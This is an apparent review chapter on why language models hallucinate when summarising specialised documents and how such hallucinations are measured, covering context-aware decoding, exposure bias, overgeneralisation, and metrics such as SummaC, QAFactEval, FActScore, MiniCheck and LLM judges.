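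A model may replace a fact in the source text with one it learned in training. This is mainly a risk when the source gives an unusual fact about a familiar subject, such as an atypical dose of a well-known drug. If the model has learned nothing about the drug, it has no usual dose to substitute.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a way to reduce the influence of stored expectations without retraining the model. Their method, *context-aware decoding*, runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without it, and favours the tokens that the document made more probable:

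new probability ∝ p(with) · [p(with) / p(without)]^α

The weight α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. With α = 1, the two doses in the example receive these scores:

2.5 mg: 0.45 · (0.45 / 0.10) = 2.03

5 mg: 0.50 · (0.50 / 0.60) = 0.42

When the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, 2.5 mg has a probability of about 0.83 and 5 mg about 0.17. The order has reversed, and in this example any weight above about 0.06 would reverse it.

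Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on models from 2023 and earlier. One test paired questions with documents in which a random name had replaced the correct answer. A model faithful to the document should answer with that name. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters did so 10% of the time with ordinary decoding and 38% with context-aware decoding at α = 1. For Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the share rose only from 73% to 77%.

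The summarisation tests used news articles, with α set to 0.5. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, LLaMA's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 77 to 88. All eight models improved on both news collections. Shi and colleagues did not test medical, legal or financial documents, and they relied on automatic scores instead of human judgements of faithfulness.

The correction can also cause errors. On ordinary questions with unaltered documents, the larger Flan-T5 model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to Flan-T5's earlier training on those questions. The method boosts whatever the document makes more probable, whether or not the document supports it at that point in the summary. If the same note listed 2.5 mg as the dose of another drug, the method could push the summary towards the wrong dose.

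Researchers are still revising context-aware decoding. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) try to stop it from making output worse, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) presents another variant.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In training, a model predicts each token from true text, but in use it continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Because of this mismatch, called *exposure bias*, the model has had little training in continuing sensibly after an error. Suppose a summariser reads a note about a blood clot in the lung but writes "pneumonia". Antibiotics often follow pneumonia in medical text, so the model may then add that the patient received antibiotics, although the note mentions only blood thinners.

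The clearest evidence comes from machine translation. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German–English system only on medical text and tested it on software documentation, law, film subtitles and the Koran. The system translated a sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", followed by a reference to a section number.

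A single annotator judged 100 sentences per domain, counting a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the content of the original. Outside medicine, 35% of the translations were hallucinations, compared with 2% for medical text. An older statistical system, which had an explicit mechanism for covering the whole source sentence, hallucinated in 4% of cases outside medicine, though its translations were less fluent.

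In the study by Müller and colleagues, the system failed because the text differed from its training data, not because it was specialised. Medicine was the familiar domain, and film dialogue was an unfamiliar one. The legal sentences, at least, were not too hard to translate. When the researchers trained a system on all five domains, the score on legal text rose from 25 to 62 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

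Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias was partly to blame. They gave similar systems further training with a method called minimum risk training, which lowers

Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Here x is the source sentence, ỹ is a translation written by the model, y is the human translation, and Δ measures how far apart the two translations are. The sum runs over a small sample of the model's own translations, so the model learns from its own output as well as from human text. Hallucinations outside medicine fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another. In medical text, the rate was already 1% to 2%.

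The method reduced hallucinations, but most remained. It also did not isolate the effect of exposure bias, because it trains the model on the quality of whole sentences instead of one token at a time, which could have helped in other ways.

A second analysis shows how the errors could persist. Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the original system gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation was clearly more probable for only the first few tokens, and after that the two were about equally probable. The source text therefore did little to stop the system from continuing a stock medical sentence once it had begun one.

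These were small systems trained on one kind of text, so their hallucination rates are a poor guide to those of a current language model, which has learned from many domains. Checking text as a model writes it still seems to help newer summarisers, however. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether a source supports an unfinished sentence. In their example, a summariser is about to call a goalkeeper Jeremy when the source supports the name Nicky. The classifier gives "Jeremy" a low score, and the software makes that token less probable before the sentence continues.

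With this check, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries as faithful as those of an 8-billion-parameter model. This gain does not show how many errors are caused by earlier ones, because the check would improve a summary even if every error were independent.

### Misread terms, abbreviations, negations and numbers

Specialised documents are easy to misread. In a clinical note, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and "denies chest pain" means the patient reports none. A summary that drops one "not" from a contract can reverse an obligation, and a misplaced decimal point can change a dose tenfold.

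Wu and colleagues found that even with the correct document, models answered questions about drug doses less accurately than average. GPT-4o got 86% right compared with 94% on average, Claude Opus 83% compared with 94%, and Llama 3 60% compared with 80%. Numbers alone can't be the reason, because the news questions also had numerical answers and GPT-4o got 97% of those right. A drug page may be harder because it can list different doses for different conditions and age groups. When the researchers added four similar documents to the prompt, Claude Opus's accuracy on doses fell from 83% to 72%, which would fit this explanation. Some errors could also come from models giving doses learned in training instead of those in the document.

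Summaries may also go wrong because tokenizers split rare words into many tokens. The name of a new drug may take five or six tokens, some of which may also appear in other drug names. This could make a model more likely to confuse two names or copy one incorrectly, but it is uncertain how much this contributes to errors in summaries.

The translation experiments only partly help to explain these errors. In Müller and colleagues' study, between 18% and 20% of the words in the software, Koran and subtitle tests had not appeared in training. Yet the system scored 17 on the software text and only 1 and 3 on the other two, so unknown words alone could not explain the difference. When the researchers randomly varied how words were split during training, the system hallucinated in 37% of translations outside medicine, compared with 35% for the ordinary system.

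Rare words were therefore probably not the main reason that system produced unrelated sentences. This result does not show whether they cause subtler mistakes in a large language model, such as writing the name of a similar drug. Neither study isolated the effect of abbreviations or negation.

### Reference summaries with unsupported statements

A summariser can also learn to add unsupported statements if the summaries in its training data contain them. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues examined 500 summaries of BBC articles from a dataset used to train summarisers. Each summary was the article's introductory sentence, written by a journalist, and it often contained information that the rest of the article did not repeat. Of these sentences, 76.9% contained something that the article did not support.

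Systems trained on these examples produced unsupported content at nearly the same rate, in 73% to 79% of their summaries. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but most of the systems' were false. The systems had apparently learned to add details without having the knowledge to get them right. This resembles the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues found in closed-book answers.

The training examples don't explain every error. Only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences misrepresented something in the article, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries. Maynez and colleagues also did not train the same system on a cleaned set of examples, so their evidence that the systems learned to add content from the training examples is that the systems and the journalists did so at similar rates.

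Something similar could happen if a hospital trained a model on its past discharge summaries. The doctors who wrote them had met the patients, and might have mentioned that someone lived alone even if the notes did not. A model trained on pairs of notes and summaries could learn to include a sentence about living arrangements, and would have to invent one when the notes didn't mention them.

Most people now ask a general model for a summary without first training it on pairs of this kind, so the BBC results are mainly of historical interest. The problem can return when an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own archive. The section on domain-adapted models discusses a case in which a model fabricated figures after financial fine-tuning.

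### Missing limits on a finding

A summary can get every name and number right and still overstate its source's findings. In a study of research summaries, one source abstract reported that dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

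*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science and psychology journals, and 100 full medical articles. Two coders classified a text as having a broad conclusion if it made a claim about a whole category of people or things instead of those studied, stated a result in the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action.

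Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts contained one, both with a plain request for a summary and with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
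| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and across the whole study it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. A temperature of 0 lowered those odds by 76% compared with 0.7. Newer models were mostly worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, and the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

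For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Those experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

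The coding rules were strict. One summary counted as an overgeneralisation because it said that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, where the abstract said "was associated". Many readers would not call that an error. Peters and Chin-Yee also checked only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether other evidence justified them. The figures are best read as how often summaries used broader wording than the source, and the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is probably lower.

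Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable statements, which would teach models to leave out qualifications. They did not test this. Their explanation for the effect of the accuracy prompt is also tentative: they compare it to the way people think of something more often when they try not to.

Differences in writing conventions may also contribute. The published counts imply that 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science and psychology journals already had a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo raised the medical figure from 20 to 50, but the science and psychology figure only from 88 to 91. The latter had little room to rise, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two domains. Still, the pattern would make sense if models write up results in the general style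 of science reporting, which would distort medical findings most because medical authors usually confine their claims to the patients they studied.

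## How hallucination in summaries is measured

To count hallucinations, researchers must decide what qualifies as one and then find every case. People can find them by reading a summary against its source. Programs can compare the words in the two texts, test whether the source entails the summary, check whether both texts give the same answers to questions, or prompt another language model to judge. These methods can give very different results for the same summary.

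The note reads, "A 71-year-old woman came to the emergency department with chest pain. Her blood test showed no sign of a heart attack. She went home the same day. The clinic will see her in two weeks."

The summary reads, "A 71-year-old woman came to hospital with chest pain. Her blood test showed a sign of a heart attack. She went home the same day with aspirin."

The summary's second sentence is an intrinsic error because it contradicts the note. The reference to aspirin is an extrinsic error because the note neither mentions aspirin nor rules it out.

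### Human annotation

In a detailed annotation scheme, annotators mark the exact words at fault, called a *span*, and label each span. Here an annotator might label "a sign" as contradicting the note and "with aspirin" as unsupported.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) applied such a scheme in *FaithBench* to 660 summaries that ten models wrote from 66 short passages. The 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, also explained their choices. When they selected words in a summary, their software highlighted the source sentences closest in meaning, because current models reword so freely that searching for matching words often fails.

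Bao and colleagues distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones. They label a hallucination *benign* if the passage does not support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so that a reader would accept it. An *unwanted* hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. A hallucination is *questionable* if people could reasonably disagree about it.

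If the summary had added that chest pain can be a symptom of heart disease, an annotator could call that benign. The claim about aspirin would not be benign, because general knowledge can't establish whether this woman received any. The benign category is therefore less useful for documents about a particular patient, contract or company than for news or encyclopedia articles.

Hallucination rates depend heavily on which categories are counted. GPT-4o hallucinated in 39% of its summaries when only unwanted cases were counted, 52% when questionable cases were added, and 66% when benign ones were added as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 49% to 84%, and the model fell from fourth place among the ten models to joint seventh. These rates are unusually high because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries had divided automatic detectors.

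Annotators often disagree, so researchers report a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two common ones, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, have essentially the same form:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 summaries as containing hallucinations, and they disagree about 10 of the 100. They agree on 90%, but if each had flagged 10 at random, they would have disagreed about 18 on average. Their agreement corrected for chance is therefore 1 − 10/18, or 0.44.

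In FaithBench, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.75 for the clear categories, consistent and unwanted. It fell to 0.68 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category. These values were calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When they worked alone, agreement was sometimes no better than chance. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) lists kappa values from 0.53 to 0.80 for four older collections of news summaries.

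Individual annotators also make plain mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 people to check answers against source documents, some of them very long. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six votes per answer.

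In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to recheck the human labels in two older collections of news summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where both models disagreed with the original label, and sided with the models in 71% of them in one collection and 87% in the other. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Even so, some apparent mistakes by automatic methods are probably mistakes in the human labels.

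### Word overlap

ROUGE, a long-established score for summaries, measures what share of the words, or runs of words, in a human-written reference summary also appear in the model's summary. Suppose a doctor's reference summary copies this sentence from a patient's note: "Her blood test showed no sign of a heart attack." If the model replaces "no" with "a", it reverses the meaning but still matches nine of the ten words and scores 90%. The correct paraphrase "Tests ruled out a heart attack" matches only three of the ten words and scores 30%.

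Counting pairs of neighbouring words doesn't solve the problem, because the false sentence matches seven of the nine pairs and the correct paraphrase matches two. Afzal and colleagues make the same point with the sentences "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany", which are nearly identical by this measure. ROUGE can indicate roughly how much of the reference a summary covers, but it is a poor test for hallucination.

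### Entailment scores

An entailment classifier estimates the probability that one text entails another. To check a summary, researchers use the source as the first text and the summary as the second. In an early test that Laban and colleagues cite, classifiers used this way were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Laban and colleagues traced the problem to length. The classifiers had learned from pairs of single sentences, and they worked badly on whole documents. In one example, a classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence:

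score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of sentences in the summary. The formula takes the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages these values. For the hospital note, the probabilities might be as follows.

| Sentence in the note | "…with chest pain" | "…a sign of a heart attack" | "…with aspirin" |
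|---|---|---|---|
| Came with chest pain | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| No sign of a heart attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Went home the same day | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Clinic in two weeks | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Highest | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The average of the three highest values is 0.37. A low value identifies a sentence that needs checking, but it doesn't distinguish the contradiction from the unsupported addition. Telling them apart requires the classifier's separate probabilities for "contradiction" and "neutral".

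Averaging can hide a single serious error. If nine sentences of a ten-sentence summary each have a highest value of 0.97 and the tenth has a highest value of 0.03, the summary scores 0.88. The method can also reject a correct sentence that combines facts from different places. "The woman with chest pain will visit the clinic" depends on the first and last sentences of the note, and neither entails it alone.

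Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses all the probabilities for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It reached a *balanced accuracy* of 74.4% on six collections of news summaries, about five points above earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of hallucinated texts flagged + share of faithful texts accepted)

Ordinary accuracy can make a useless detector look good. In SummEval, one of the collections that Atasoy and colleagues rechecked, 18% of the summaries contained a hallucination. A detector that accepted every summary would be right 82% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

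### Questions and answers

Questions about a faithful summary should have the same answers in the summary and its source. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a metric based on this idea, and *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) improved it. The software selects a noun phrase from the summary and generates a question whose answer is that phrase. It then answers the question from the source and compares the two answers. The score is the average over all the questions.

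For "aspirin", the question might be "What did the woman take home?" The note contains no answer, so the score is zero. Extrinsic errors often show up this way. For "a sign of a heart attack", the question might be "What did her blood test show?", and the answer from the note is "no sign of a heart attack". The answers conflict, but five of their six words match, so scoring them by word overlap would give 83% and have the same flaw as ROUGE.

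To compare answers, Fabbri and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings of how well two answers match. In their development tests, this raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 78%. Giving unanswerable questions a score of zero made a similar difference. Without that rule, the software could take the most likely phrase from the source as its answer, even if that phrase appeared in a different context.

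Balanced accuracy also depends on which phrases the software asks about. It fell to 66% when the software asked only about named entities, such as people and places, because a typical summary contained only about three. This version could miss both errors in the hospital summary, since neither a heart attack nor aspirin is a named entity of that kind.

On the final test, QAFactEval, which uses question answering, scored 77.8%, compared with 75.7% for the best entailment method. Combining the two approaches raised the score to 79.5%, which suggests that they detect partly different errors. These results come from news summaries generated by systems that predate ChatGPT.

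### Atomic claims

The last sentence of the hospital summary is partly right, because the woman did go home the same day. Such mixtures are common. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT combined supported and unsupported information. They therefore split a text into atomic claims and score it as

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[the reference supports a]

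where A is the set of claims in text y, the sum runs over every claim a in A, and the bracket equals 1 if the reference supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers.

Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the reference for biographies, most of them generated without a source document. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity AI with web search scored 71%. The formula measures factuality when the reference is Wikipedia and faithfulness when the reference is the source document.

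The hospital summary contains about seven claims: the patient is a woman, she is 71, she came to hospital, she had chest pain, her test showed a sign of a heart attack, she went home the same day, and she took aspirin home. The note supports five, so the score is 71%. An evaluator who treated the whole first sentence as one claim would count four claims, two of them supported, and the score would be 50%. Both ways of splitting the text are valid, so scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same procedure.

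The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so "The patient is a woman" counts as much as the false report of a heart attack. Min and colleagues state this as an assumption. They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, and that the reference does not contradict itself. All three assumptions can fail in a long medical record, where an early diagnosis may conflict with a later one.

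Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. A language model splits the text into claims, software retrieves relevant passages, and a model checks each claim against them. The resulting scores differed from the human ones by less than 2%. This figure applies to a model's overall score, where mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, so the verdicts on individual claims may be less reliable. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source implementation of this method.

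### Trained detectors

Other researchers train a small model to recognise unsupported statements. This takes thousands of examples of errors, and labelling them by hand is slow. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) instead used GPT-4 to produce the training examples for *MiniCheck*.

Training on pairs of documents written by GPT-4 teaches the detector to combine information from several sentences, which a method that keeps only the best source sentence can't do. For the claim "She went home the same day", for example, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only when combined, such as "She arrived on Tuesday morning" and "She left on Tuesday evening". It then writes one document that includes both sentences and another that leaves one out, so only the first document supports the claim.

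The best MiniCheck model was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 existing entailment examples. It scores each sentence and classifies those scoring above 0.5 as supported. Across ten human-labelled datasets, its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test cases cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting sentences into atomic claims first did not consistently help. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4.

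HHEM, a detector from the company Vectara, gives a whole summary a score between 0 and 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A single score for the whole text can miss a small error. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that HHEM accepted most of the summaries when it scored each one whole, and caught more hallucinations when it scored them in segments.

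Checking smaller units does not always improve accuracy, however. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested an open version of HHEM on whole summaries and on separate claims. Checking separate claims raised its balanced accuracy from 53% to 67% on FaithBench, but lowered it from 69% to 61% on summaries of meetings. The drop may be because each extra check adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a correct summary.

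### Language models as judges

A general language model can also act as a judge if the prompt contains the source, the summary and an instruction to look for unsupported statements. Atasoy and colleagues asked the model for a short explanation followed by the first unsupported words. On the hospital summary, a good judge would return only "a sign" and leave out the aspirin, which comes later. Such a prompt can therefore be used to count the summaries that contain a hallucination, but not the total number of hallucinations.

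GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the original human labels for 87% to 89% of the SummEval summaries, only a few points better than labelling every summary as free of hallucination. About half the summaries in the other collection, QAGS-C, contained a hallucination, so the models' 86% and 88% agreement with those labels is stronger evidence that they can detect hallucinations. After the adjudicators revised the disputed labels, agreement on QAGS-C rose to 90% and 96%.

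Tamber and colleagues compared judges with trained detectors on four collections of summaries. In the table, each method scores whole summaries, and the two plain judges use the same prompt.

| Method | Average balanced accuracy, four collections | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-weight version | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 77.4% | 62.5% |
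| o3-mini as judge | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | not reported | 84.0% |

The FaithBench column puts HHEM and GPT-4o at a slight disadvantage, because Bao and colleagues had used both to select difficult passages. Tamber and colleagues also left out the benign and questionable cases. In the original FaithBench test, which included them, no detector exceeded 58%. A differently worded prompt raised o3-mini's result on FaithBench from 63% to 69%.

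Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which adds human annotations to the judge's prompt. Each FaithBench passage has ten summaries by different models. When the judge evaluates one, its prompt also contains the other nine, with the errors people marked in them, a label for each error and references to the source. If several models had added aspirin to the hospital note and annotators had marked it as unsupported, the judge could use those annotations to recognise the same error in a new summary.

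FaithJudge relies on annotations of other summaries of the same document, which makes it useful for comparing new models on a fixed set of documents. It is much less useful to a hospital that wants to check a summary of a new patient's notes, because those notes have no annotated summaries yet.

Even an accurate judge can distort a hallucination rate. On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 81.3% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the consistent ones. If a model's true rate is r and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates elsewhere, then

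reported rate = 0.813r + 0.133(1 − r)

If FaithJudge made mistakes as often as it does on FaithBench, a true hallucination rate of 5% would be measured as about 17%, and a true rate of 20% as about 27%, so a fourfold difference between two models would shrink to a ratio of about 1.6. FaithBench is deliberately difficult, and FaithJudge should make fewer mistakes on ordinary summaries. But when hallucinations are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them.

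The measured hallucination rate for the same text also depends on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models check 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, including summaries and answers to questions, for hallucinations. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 6% of them, o3-mini 10% and Llama 4 Maverick 14%. Gemini was also lenient with the other two models' responses and ranked o3-mini slightly above itself, so its low figure cannot be explained simply by a bias towards its own work.

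Two results from Chen and colleagues, who tested answers to questions instead of summaries, suggest further caution. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers that were flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 0.69 on their new collection, slightly better than the 0.66 scored by a detector trained on labelled examples. On sources longer than 5,000 characters, a length many contracts and medical records far exceed, the judge's score fell to 0.62 and the trained detector's to 0.50.

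A detector's score also depends on the type of error in the test. The same kind of trained detector scored 0.996 on answers that a model had deliberately made wrong, and at most 0.67 on naturally occurring errors. The deliberate errors were easy to separate from correct answers, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector works in practice.

### The unit of counting

Even if everyone agrees about the two errors in the hospital summary, its hallucination rate is 100% when counted by summary, 67% by sentence and 29% by atomic claim. Across many summaries, the rates are related. If each of n claims has an independent probability p of being wrong, the share of summaries with at least one error is

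1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2% per claim, the result depends heavily on length.

| Claims in the summary | Summaries with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 55% |

A developer could describe a model as 98% accurate per claim or, if errors are independent, as producing a hallucination in about a third of its 20-claim summaries. Real errors are not fully independent, since one mistake can lead to another, so a rate per claim can't be converted into a rate per summary without knowing how errors cluster. The share of summaries affected could be anywhere from 2%, if every error fell in summaries that were wrong throughout, to 40%, if no summary contained more than one error.

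The unit causes even more trouble when detectors have to locate an error. One annotator might mark "a sign" in the hospital summary and another "a sign of a heart attack". *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) gives an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

Belikova and Rykov also measured how well human annotators agreed with one another on 154 texts. They treated one person's marks as a prediction and compared them with everyone else's. When only identical spans counted as a match, the average F1 was 0.29 against the words that most of the others had marked, and 0.07 against the words that anyone else had marked. They propose a score that accepts any span lying inside a reference span, which gave 0.41 against the majority's words and 0.75 against anyone's. Their tests showed that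 this score can be gamed, since marking a single character inside each reference span earns a perfect 1.00.

Researchers also use different rules to combine several people's labels into one, and Atasoy and colleagues describe two of them. In SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score. In QAGS-C, a sentence counts as consistent if at least two of three experts accept it, and a summary passes if all its sentences do. Suppose each expert independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a faithful one-sentence summary. The SummEval rule would label about 14% of such summaries as hallucinated, and the QAGS-C rule less than 1%.

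### Length, refusals and omissions

Cutting the hospital summary down to "A woman had chest pain" would remove its two errors but make it nearly useless. Copying the note word for word would also avoid hallucination, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the length of the summaries. Vectara reports the average length beside the rate, which helps readers notice when a model makes few errors because it writes very little or copies most of the source.

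The way refusals are counted can also change the rate. Suppose a model summarises 80 of 100 notes, hallucinates in four of those summaries, and declines the other 20. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and reports the answer rate separately, so the model would have a hallucination rate of 5% and an answer rate of 80%. Tamber and colleagues' newer ranking counts a failure to produce a meaningful summary as a hallucination, so the rate would be 24%. FActScore also excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies and InstructGPT, an earlier model, less than 1%, so their scores cover somewhat different sets of people. If ChatGPT tended to decline the more obscure people, its score is too high relative to InstructGPT's.

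The hospital summary also leaves out the clinic appointment, an error that no hallucination rate would include. If the patient missed the appointment as a result, she could come to more harm than from reading about aspirin she never received. Entailment scores, QAFactEval, FActScore and the detectors all start from what the summary contains, so they can't measure what it omits.

Reversing the question-answering method can reveal omissions. Software generates questions from the source, such as "When will the clinic see her?", and tries to answer them from the summary. Laban and colleagues describe earlier metrics that do this, including one that works in both directions. But a good summary leaves out most of its source on purpose. Fabbri and colleagues therefore generated questions only from the summary, since questions from the source may test whether a summary is relevant rather than faithful.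 For hospital notes, doctors would first have to specify what every summary must contain, such as the diagnosis, current drugs and follow-up appointments.

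## How well the measures work on specialised text

Researchers developed most automatic measures of hallucination on news and other general text. A detector is a trained model, so a change of domain can affect it as well as the summariser it checks. An entailment classifier that has seen few trial reports may reject a correct paraphrase because the terms are unfamiliar, or accept a false one because it treats two similar terms as the same. If a detector flags more hallucinations in medicine than in news, the cause could be the summariser, the detector or both.

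### Metrics built for news

Ramprasad and colleagues compared four automatic metrics with expert judgements in three domains. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL each summarised 50 news articles, 50 legislative bills and 50 medical papers from PubMed. Two experts in each domain (linguists for news, attorneys for bills, doctors for medicine) marked the summary sentences that the source did not support. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the experts' judgements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric ranked the summaries in the same order as the experts did, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

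| Metric | News | Legal bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval, also based on questions | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC, highest values only | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The PubMed column is weak evidence. Ramprasad and colleagues caution that the experts found few errors in those summaries, which left the metrics little to detect. A shortage of errors lowers the correlation even for a perfect metric. If experts label each summary as sound or flawed, and a metric scores every flawed summary below every sound one, the rank correlation is about √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of flawed summaries. The correlation is then 0.87 when half the summaries are flawed, but 0.38 when 5% are. With about 100 summaries, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.1, so all four PubMed values are compatible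 with zero.

The fall on legal bills is harder to dismiss. Part of it may be because the experts agreed with each other less on bills (0.72) than on news (0.80) or medicine (0.85), and no metric can closely match inconsistent judgements.

A much cruder measure, the share of three-word sequences that a summary copied from its source, did at least as well as all four metrics. Its correlation with factuality was 0.61 for news, 0.38 for bills and 0.16 for PubMed. The metrics may therefore do well on news partly because they detect copying.

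### Detectors trained on general text

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a detector transfers to a new domain. They trained DeBERTa, a general-purpose classifier, on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a collection of answers, dialogues and summaries in which half the responses were written by ChatGPT to be false. The detector reached an F1 of 0.92 on new examples from HaluEval, but 0.52 on SciFact, which pairs biomedical claims with research abstracts that support or contradict them.

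Even an F1 of 0.52 overstates how well the detector performed. It labelled nearly every biomedical claim a hallucination, and only 35% of its labels were right. If the abstracts contradicted 37 of the 106 test claims, a program that labelled all 106 as hallucinations would have the same accuracy and F1.

Chundru and Biswas also trained three detectors on 484 SciFact examples. The table's last column is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

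| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Ranks a false claim above a true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval only | 35% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| DeBERTa trained on SciFact only | 60% | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 47% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 76% | 0.63 | 0.81 |

PubMedBERT, which had already learned from biomedical papers, did much better than DeBERTa when trained on the same 484 examples. This suggests that familiarity with biomedical text helped, though the two models also differ in design. The F1 scores alone, 0.52 and 0.63, make the improvement look smaller than it was.

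An accuracy of 76% on only 106 test claims has a margin of error of about eight points. Some of the drop may also reflect the gap between planted and natural errors that Chen and colleagues found, rather than the change of subject, because HaluEval's false statements came from ChatGPT and SciFact's did not.

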